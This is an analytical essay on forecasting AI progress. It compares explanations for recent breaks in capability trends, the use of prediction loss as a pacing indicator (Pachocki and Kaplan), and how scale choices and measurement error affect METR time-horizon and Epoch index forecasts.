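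Cotra works out how much help AI would have to give. Capability depends on both the computing power used in training and the quality of the methods. Let $s$ be the share of past progress that came from better methods. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, progress in methods must speed up by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

Methods would have to improve 3 times as fast if they contributed half of past progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they contributed two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses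 that labour today would have to become around 10 times as productive.

Researchers at Anthropic informally report that AI speeds them up by a factor of about 12, which fits Cotra's argument, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Kwa (2026) uses a firmer measurement, which is that Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is worth as much as before, every standard economic model that Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute the assumptions. Even if Kwa is right, a factor of 2 is far below the factor of 10 that Cotra's argument requires.

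The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, in a November 2026 comment on a thread that began in 2024. On this account, the 2024 break was mostly a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models led the field for so long in that period that the industry's trend and OpenAI's were almost the same. Anthropic's trend did not break until late 2025, and each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the earlier speed-up, because agents were not yet good enough. The later one could simply be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI.

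Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The table gives the average slope between pairs of each company's leading models.

| Models compared | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 15 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | August 2025 to April 2026 | 17 |
| Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11 |
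| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

The dates of the breaks match nostalgebraist's account. Anthropic's slope hardly changed in 2024 and then rose by a factor of 1.7, while OpenAI's changed little after 2024. OpenAI's first break looks far larger than a factor of two here because its ordinary models barely improved between GPT-4 and o1. Individual scores are uncertain by about 3 points in each direction, so comparisons over short periods are unreliable. For example, starting from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 instead of GPT-5 in August gives OpenAI a slope of 21 points a year, which suggests a second speed-up for OpenAI too.

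Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but the company's slope stayed about the same for another seven months, which is a difficulty for the late-reasoning explanation. nostalgebraist's argument works only if reasoning training became large at Anthropic later in the year. METR saw internal figures that could settle this, on reinforcement learning and on computing power by type of training, and still favoured AI assistance as the main cause of the present rate. It was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But of the eleven Anthropic researchers it quotes, one prefers a non-AI explanation, which the company redacted, and two mentioned hiring.

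The two accounts can both be right. Reasoning training could have started the speed-up in late 2025, and AI assistance could have kept it going as the easier gains ran out. dprkay prefers a similar interpretation, in which progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached about 2 times.

### Evidence from other companies

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues against METR's conclusion on the grounds that if AI assistance doubles the pace of research at one company, rivals with similar tools should also speed up. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, and data that OpenAI published in November show its researchers using about ten times as much AI output as in July. Code per person has also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. If experiments limit progress, extra code adds little.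 However, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that a different indicator, OpenAI's prediction loss, began to improve much faster in early 2026.

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a company without a break. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the company's October report, in which it found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

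A steady index at Google DeepMind shows that having AI write most of the code is not enough to double the rate of progress. It doesn't rule out that AI assistance did so at Anthropic, whose models may have become useful for research earlier. Google DeepMind's view may also be changing. In a late November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, called AI's help in building newer AI a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

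Differences between developers also complicate fitting an industry-wide trend. The frontier is the highest score by any developer on each date. If every developer improved along its own straight line, each new leader would be on a steeper line than the one it overtook, so the frontier would bend upwards at each change of leader even though no developer had sped up.

Totals behave similarly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the revenue growth of frontier AI companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew. Fitting each company separately avoids both effects but leaves even fewer points per line.

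### How far to extend the new slope

The cause of the break determines what a forecaster should expect next. After a jump caused by one larger model, progress continues at the old slope. If the break happened because reasoning training reached Anthropic late, OpenAI's experience is the best guide, and the new slope should stay roughly constant for a year or two. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, so even the new slope is too shallow. The table gives numbers for each case. Those for AI assistance are based on the purely illustrative assumption that the slope doubles every year.

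| Explanation | Slope after the break, AECI points a year | Months to gain 20 points | Months to gain 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One larger model | 15 | 16 | 47 |
| Larger model and a faster rate (dprkay) | 25 | 10 | 29 |
| Late reasoning training | 29 | 8 | 25 |
| AI assistance | 29, doubling each year | 7 | 15 |

For a threshold 20 points away, the predicted dates differ by less than two months depending on whether late reasoning training or AI assistance explains the break, so a forecaster can extend the new slope without deciding between them. For a threshold 60 points away, the dates differ by more than nine months. Cotra warns that progress won't necessarily keep speeding up even if AI caused the break. Ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate.

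Seth Lifland points to an Anthropic post from early December that gives an unreleased model an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. Commenters in the same thread calculated that this increase fits the recent trend of about 2 points a month. One of them noted that another Anthropic document gives 177.1 for Claude Mythos 5.2, released together with Fable 5.2, and suspected that Anthropic had weighted the benchmarks slightly differently. That 2.3-point difference is about a month of progress at the recent rate, so comparing single models a few months apart can't show whether the slope is still changing.

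For a nearby threshold, the choice of starting model can matter almost as much as the choice of slope. According to the same commenter, the AI Futures Model's automated coder corresponds to 183 on the public ECI. Starting from Fable 5.2's 173, the industry's rate of 14 points a year reaches that level in late July 2027, and Anthropic's recent rate of 25 reaches it in early April. The commenter estimates that the unreleased model would score about 180. Starting from that score would bring the April date forward by more than three months, to around the end of 2026.

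## The case for tracking prediction loss instead of task scores

ECI and the time horizon rate a finished AI system by the tasks it completes, while prediction loss comes from an earlier stage of development called pretraining. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Reinforcement learning and other later training turn this base model into a system that can hold a conversation, write code or work through a problem. Prediction loss, also called log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or simply loss, measures how badly the base model predicts text it did not see in training.

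### How log-perplexity works

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the calculation. For each token in the text, look up the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to that token, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.07. If a better model gives the last token a probability of 0.2, the loss falls to 0.84. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, here 2.9 for the first model and 2.3 for the second. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

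When a developer scales up a fixed training method, loss usually falls along a curve close to

$$L = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $L_\infty$ is a floor set by the part of the text that no model could predict. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining gap above the floor. The fall is smooth because loss averages over a huge number of tokens and rewards every small improvement in a prediction. A task score can sit near zero and then jump, since a pass-or-fail test gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

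### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. On this view, the best way to track AI progress is to measure how much better models are getting at prediction. Developers rarely publish their loss figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's on 22 November 2026.

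OpenAI measures loss on a dataset from its own source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the loss values alongside the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The table's third column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right token.

| Model | Loss | Probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
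| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

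Soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring and aligning models would keep up.

Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. The developers would then move on to the next limit.

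### What a forecaster gains

Loss puts models from 2022 to the present on one scale, while many benchmarks went from too hard to too easy over that period. Measuring it requires only unseen text, so forecasters don't have to time people on month-long tasks. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a forecaster who counts only computing power would miss. These improvements are large. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far less.

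However, loss that falls smoothly with compute may not fall smoothly over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two line segments to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Even in the slow early period, much of the decline came from the drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that loss hardly changed over the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

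The frontier time horizon kept doubling while OpenAI's loss stayed flat, so a forecaster who tracked only that loss would have missed most of the progress.

The right slope for forecasting depends on why loss began to fall faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) does not claim to know the reason, but considers the default explanation to be that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. On this account, a new base model, codenamed Spud, arrived around March 2026 with two years of accumulated research in it, and OpenAI followed it with larger training runs. If this is right, the steep slope since February partly reflects delayed gains, and the average slope over the whole period is a better guide to the future.

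The next table shows how long OpenAI would take to get from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. The middle row assumes the 0.76 model dates from about September 2026.

| Slope used | Fall in loss per year | Months to 0.70 | Months to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 33 | 44 |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.043 | 17 | 22 |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 | 6 |

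The forecast therefore runs from early 2027 to 2030, a wide range for a threshold so close to the present value. Forecasters who track loss still face the argument about trend breaks.

### Doubts about the measurement

Part of the flat stretch may come from a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, which has a larger vocabulary. If the new tokenizer fit 5% more text into each token, an equally good model would have the same total of negative logarithms for a passage, but that total would be divided by fewer tokens, so a loss of 0.91 would become about 0.96. GPT-4o's reported loss of about 0.904 would then be a real improvement on GPT-4 that the chart doesn't show.

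The choice of text could bias the trend in the other direction. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's code dataset faster than their general ability grows. OpenAI also acknowledges that the dataset is small.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training methods and text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the training text varied, they too could not fairly compare the models by their loss on one fixed dataset, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks instead. They found that better data had made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better models and methods had made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. The training runs were tiny by frontier standards, but if the result holds at larger scale, much of the progress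 in pretraining comes from changes to the data, which make loss on a fixed dataset hard to interpret.

Forecasting is also difficult because the loss floor is unknown. Lowering loss from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 13% of the gap to the floor if the floor is 0.30, but 38% if it is 0.60. With an invented exponent $\alpha$ of 0.1, that takes about 4 times as much compute in the first case and about 110 times as much in the second. A straight line fitted to loss has no floor, so it would eventually predict losses below the real one.

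### From loss to ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss gives only the date when a model will reach a given loss. To date a milestone, the forecaster also needs to know what that model will be able to do, and no one has a reliable way to work this out. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on it. The table of abilities was written after they had appeared, so it cannot show that anyone could have predicted them from loss.

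Researchers can partly map loss to benchmark scores by fitting a curve to results from small models and extending it to larger ones. Predicting scores directly from the training budget may work better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, which extrapolated better than earlier methods. The law applies when the amount of training text per model parameter stays fixed, and outsiders seldom know how much text a frontier model was trained on or how many parameters it has. It also requires a benchmark for each ability, so it can't help with abilities that nobody has thought to test.

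### Kaplan's reply from Anthropic

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer answered Pachocki and published the company's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their levels.

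Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. His most important objection for forecasters is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

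Anthropic's data include several models with almost the same loss and very different scores on AECI, the company's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. The gaps between OpenAI's models are wider:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
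| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points, about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's rate before its late-2025 speed-up. Of these models, GPT-4.5 would rank first by loss, but it ranks third by AECI.

The same table also partly supports Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was trained as a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model also combines a much lower loss with a clear gain in overall capability. A better base model seems to help, but a forecaster can't tell how much without also knowing about the later training.

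Kaplan also objects that developers could change their loss figure through the way they set up training or format the evaluation. To take a crude example, a developer could raise the loss with little change in ability by mixing every prediction half and half with a random guess over the whole vocabulary. The probability of each right token would roughly halve, which would add about $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then have a loss of 1.45, much worse than GPT-3.5, although it would still rank the possible next tokens in the same order. An inspector would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

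Kaplan expects that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Anthropic also warns that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

These last objections matter to a forecaster only if developers adopt the limit. Developers now have little reason to make their loss look high. A limit would give them a reason, and the relation between loss and capability measured in earlier years would no longer be a good guide.

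### How much models improve at a fixed loss

How much progress would a limit on loss leave untouched? A study of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives an estimate. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all more recent than the models' training data, and adjusted the results for differences in tokenizers. The next step was to fit

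$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The coefficient $c$ is the yearly gain in ECI among models whose base models predict text equally well. We estimate it at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so ECI at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35 to 75%). The formula fitted well, with an $R^2$ of 0.90.

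If the result applies to the leading companies, a strict limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Gaining 20 ECI points takes 18 months at the open-weight frontier's rate and 35 months at the fixed-loss rate. The fixed-loss time ranges from 27 to 50 months across the interval for $c$.

Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the result barely depended on which kind Ivanov used. This suggests that measuring loss on code distorts the trend less than Ord fears, at least for open-weight models.

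Ivanov is unsure whether the 52% carries over to closed models. Under a limit, developers would move money and staff from pretraining to later training and longer computation on each answer, so progress at a fixed loss could speed up. Open-weight developers may also be able to raise their scores by training on the answers of stronger closed models, which the leaders can't do. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so 19 models over 18 months are not many for separating the effect of release date from that of loss. Looking at one company at a time changed Ivanov's estimate more than other checks did, although 52% stayed within the error range every time.

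OpenAI's record suggests that pretraining's share of capability gains isn't constant. From GPT-4o to o3, nearly all of the gain came while loss stayed the same. In 2026 loss fell quickly again, so pretraining probably contributed much more. A forecaster who uses one fixed ratio to convert a loss trend into a capability trend is assuming that the share will stay constant.

### Starting from the difficulty of the task

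Prediction loss keeps falling while a task score is stuck at zero. But it doesn't show which tasks will become possible next, and extrapolating scores is no better for tasks that AI can't yet do. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters should instead ask how hard such tasks are and what resources they require.

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks on which AI already has some minimal competence. Extrapolation has a poor record on other tasks. A 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time and included no programming, mathematics, image generation or reading comprehension. Extrapolating from that list would have missed the abilities that mattered most by 2025. A straight line through AI's near-zero scores on robotics or general remote work could put success decades or even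 centuries away, but Erdil considers such dates worthless because scores have so often jumped.

The alternative starts with the human brain as proof that a task is possible with certain resources. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's learning up to age 30 takes about $10^{24}$ operations. AI developers can already match both figures, and on most tasks they have at least as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one that fits in a genome of under 100 megabytes, using far fewer than $10^{45}$ operations of search.

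This reasoning also suggests that AI should reach human level first on tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has given people no especially efficient algorithm. Scientific reasoning fits that description better than seeing or moving. Erdil made this argument in March 2025, and the mathematical breakthroughs Pachocki describes are what we would expect if it is right.

Dates are much harder to get from this method. Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find a good enough algorithm is equally likely to fall in any factor-of-ten band between what developers have used so far and $10^{45}$ operations. They have used somewhere between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the 15 to 19 remaining bands, which gives a 16 to 20% chance of human-level AI by then. Erdil halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the model. He then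 argues that the real figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The answer depends mostly on the upper limit, about which almost nothing is known. Lowering it from $10^{45}$ to $10^{35}$ raises the chance by 2030 from 20% to 60% before the halving. The method also still needs an extrapolated trend to produce a date, in this case the thousandfold growth in compute. If that growth continued at the same pace, the chance would reach 50% between about 2037 and 2041, or in the 2050s if the probabilities were halved.

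## Does the indicator's scale measure equal steps in capability?

Two indicators can rank the same AI systems in the same order but space them differently, and the spacing determines whether a trend looks straight, steepening or levelling off. Rescaling an indicator can bend a straight trend without changing the order, so disagreements about the shape of AI progress are partly about which scale to use.

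The table shows an invented indicator that rises by 10 points a year, together with its square (divided by 100) and its square root. On each scale, a forecaster fits a straight line to the four values and extends it to the same milestone.

| | Indicator | Squared | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Year 1 | 20 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Year 2 | 30 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Year 3 | 40 | 16 | 6.3 |
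| Milestone | 60 | 36 | 7.7 |
| Months from year 3 to the milestone | 24 | 50 | 15 |

A forecaster using the squared scale would report that progress is speeding up, and one using the square root would report a slowdown. If the original indicator $x$ rises in a straight line at rate $v$, and the new one is $y = g(x)$, then

$$\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} = g''(x)\,v^2$$

so all of the new trend's curvature comes from $g$.

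Rescaling an indicator doesn't change the forecast if the forecaster also converts the fitted curve. The straight line for the original indicator becomes $(1+t)^2$ on the squared scale, and it still reaches 36 after 24 months. The three forecasts differ because each forecaster assumed that progress is linear on their own scale. Choosing between them therefore requires a reason to think that equal steps on a particular scale are equal steps in capability.

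Hours are a poor scale for measuring equal steps in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12, so measured in hours, one new version added more than all previous AI progress combined. In log hours, the increase was about 1.3 doublings, which is more plausible. But doublings aren't equal steps in usefulness either. METR warned in January that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take people longer to fix.

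The spacing of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on the S-shaped formula that Epoch AI assumes. Under that formula, each point adds the same amount to the logarithm of a model's odds of success on a given benchmark (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A different S-shaped formula would space the models differently, so any claim about relative speed depends on the choice of formula. METR's estimate that Anthropic's index now rises 1.9 times as fast as before implies a similar speed-up in capability only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

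### Human time and difficulty for AI

Log hours would be a natural scale if every doubling of human time made a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their main model gives each AI an ability $\alpha$ and each task a difficulty $\theta$, and estimates both from the record of passes and fails:

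$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\theta, \qquad \theta = f(\log_2 t) + \text{error}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time, and $\beta$ is the same for every AI. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. It can be curved but never decreases. METR's method amounts to assuming that $f$ is a straight line.

The fitted $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

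To check that the bend was more than noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era AI systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curve moved some of these horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods gave nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems.

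A flat stretch like this can make the time horizon accelerate even when ability grows steadily. Suppose AI gains enough ability every six months for one ordinary doubling, and going from 2 to 30 minutes takes no more ability than one ordinary doubling. The horizon would go from 1 minute to 2 in the first six months, to 30 in the next six, and to 60 in the six after that. A straight line in log minutes from the first measurement to the last gives a doubling time of three months. Extending that line predicts month-long tasks in less than two years, but at one doubling every six months they would take nearly four.

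This flat stretch can explain very little of the suspected 2024 speed-up in METR's published figures, although the frontier crossed most of it at around that time, between GPT-4 in March 2023 (a horizon of about 4 minutes) and o1 in December 2024 (about 39 minutes). Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities directly, stretched and shifted to match METR's scale, and the results were almost identical to METR's log horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, and each ability estimate draws on tasks of every length. Any bend in METR's published trend therefore also appears on the ability scale.

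This is good evidence for using METR's log horizons to measure ability on these tasks, but it makes them less trustworthy as lengths of time. A forecaster whose threshold is 167 hours needs to know how much ability a 167-hour task requires. That depends on the shape of $f$ beyond 30 hours, where the suite Nguyen and Fithian analysed has no tasks. They see no reason to expect $f$ to stay straight there, and they sketch a hypothetical curve that flattens and then steepens.

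The dispute over AI 2027's model is largely about this unmeasured part of the curve. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 8% less new skill than the one before, $f$ flattens, and steady gains in ability make the horizon double faster and faster. If, as titotal suggests, year-long jobs need disproportionately more experience, $f$ would get steeper and the doublings would slow down.

Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty outside software. For example, Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. With a correlation that low, we can infer little from a doubling of the horizon about which tasks an AI can do.

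### Errors that shift a trend and errors that tilt it

Even if log hours were the ideal scale, METR could have measured the hours wrongly. Suppose that the measured horizon $H$ is related to the true horizon $h$ by

$$H = k\,h^c, \qquad \log_2 H = \log_2 k + c\log_2 h$$

If $c$ is 1, every horizon is wrong by the same factor $k$. The line moves up or down but its slope stays the same, so the level-shift rule applies. If $c$ is above 1, the error grows with task length. The slope is too steep by a factor of $c$, and the measured doubling time is too short by the same factor.

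How much an error in recorded task lengths changes the doubling time depends on which part of the trend the forecaster fits. Suppose that a task recorded as 16 hours really takes people 8. If the error builds up evenly from one-minute tasks upward, the measured trend has 9.9 doublings when it should have 8.9, and a measured doubling time of 4.3 months should be 4.8. If the error builds up only above one hour, and the forecaster fits only that part, the measured trend has four doublings when it should have three, and the same 4.3 months should be 5.7.

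Most of the errors that ErnestScribbler examined shift the whole trend up or down, which is why doubling times changed by less than 10% while horizons changed much more. For example, counting failed human attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest models' horizons had grown by 28% and the newest models' by 47%, the difference would be only 0.2 doublings, which would change the doubling time by 2% over a trend of ten doublings. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

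METR's March note on modelling choices raises more concern about the slope, because most of the changes it examines affect the newest models more than the older ones.

| Change to the method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Effect on earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | |
| Other success curves | down to about 8 hours | Generally smaller |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours | Smaller |
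| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | Mostly within 10% |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | Little before Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes | |

METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks span lengths from one second to 30 hours, so the result depends heavily on which topics happen to be common among tasks of a given length. METR's published confidence intervals already account for this uncertainty. Running each task several times adds less information than it seems to, because an AI's attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted a task repeatedly, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

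METR tried 11 alternatives to its usual formula for the success curve. It tested each by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting how the AI would do on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each AI, as METR does in its published results, apparently adds more noise than information.

The drop from 12 hours to 7 on private tasks comes almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research problems. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 passed one of these five on every attempt, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Scores on three others rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the model is simply good at optimisation problems.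 If so, its 12-hour figure depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

Noise in the human times is a subtler problem. METR used expert estimates for the 29% of tasks that lacked usable human timings. It estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include many whose length METR overestimated by chance. An AI that passes these gets credit for longer tasks than it completed, which mostly affects the strongest models because only they pass many of them.

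METR can't remove the noise in the human times, so it estimated the noise's effect by adding more. It multiplied the times by random factors and refitted the horizons on 200 altered datasets at each noise level. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon tended to rise with the noise, and extrapolating this trend back to zero noise gave the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain and that the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% cut.

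These corrections would noticeably slow the recent trend. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours a year later, doubling every 3.3 months. If the end point was instead 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time was 4.1 months, and at 5 hours 20 minutes it was 5 months. This is compatible with ErnestScribbler's much smaller changes, because a trend fitted to many models over several years depends far less on its last point than a comparison between two models a year apart.

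ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people did the harder tasks. If they did, the bias would work in the opposite direction. Stronger people finish sooner, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones. The newest horizons would then be too low, and the real doubling time would be shorter than measured.

### Comparing AI with people at each length

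The 50% horizon requires AI to reach the same success rate at every task length, though people also succeed less often on longer tasks. A logistic curve fitted to the results of METR's human testers falls to 50% at 98 minutes. Extrapolated to month-long tasks, the curve gives them about a 3% chance of success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different indicator, the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the human testers.

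This *human-relative horizon* is the point where the two success curves cross. If the AI has a 50% horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$, and people have $h_H$ and $\beta_H$, the curves cross at a length $t^*$ given by

$$\log t^* = \frac{\beta\log h - \beta_H\log h_H}{\beta - \beta_H}$$

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success curve crossed the human testers' curve at about 4.5 hours. GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones, because human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

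The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Its trend also had a different shape. The author compared an exponential with a hyperbola using Akaike weights, which divide the support between curves after penalising extra parameters. For the 50% horizon, the exponential got 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45. For the human-relative horizon, the hyperbola got 0.99. The author warns that these results depend heavily on which of the few AI models are included in the fit.

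The extra curvature comes from the formula's denominator, which is zero when the AI and human slopes match. AI slopes had been getting closer to the human slope. If steady progress in $\beta$ closes the gap at a constant rate, even the logarithm of $t^*$ becomes infinite on a finite date.

Claude Opus 4.5 came close to that point in November 2025. Each doubling of task length lowered its log-odds of success by 0.40, compared with 0.38 for people and 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The human-relative horizon was 440 minutes for the OpenAI model and 444 billion minutes, or 3.7 million working years, for Claude. The post cautions against taking Claude's figure literally. The figure is very sensitive to the slope, and would fall to roughly 70 working years if Claude's slope were 0.42 instead of 0.40 and its 50% horizon stayed the same.

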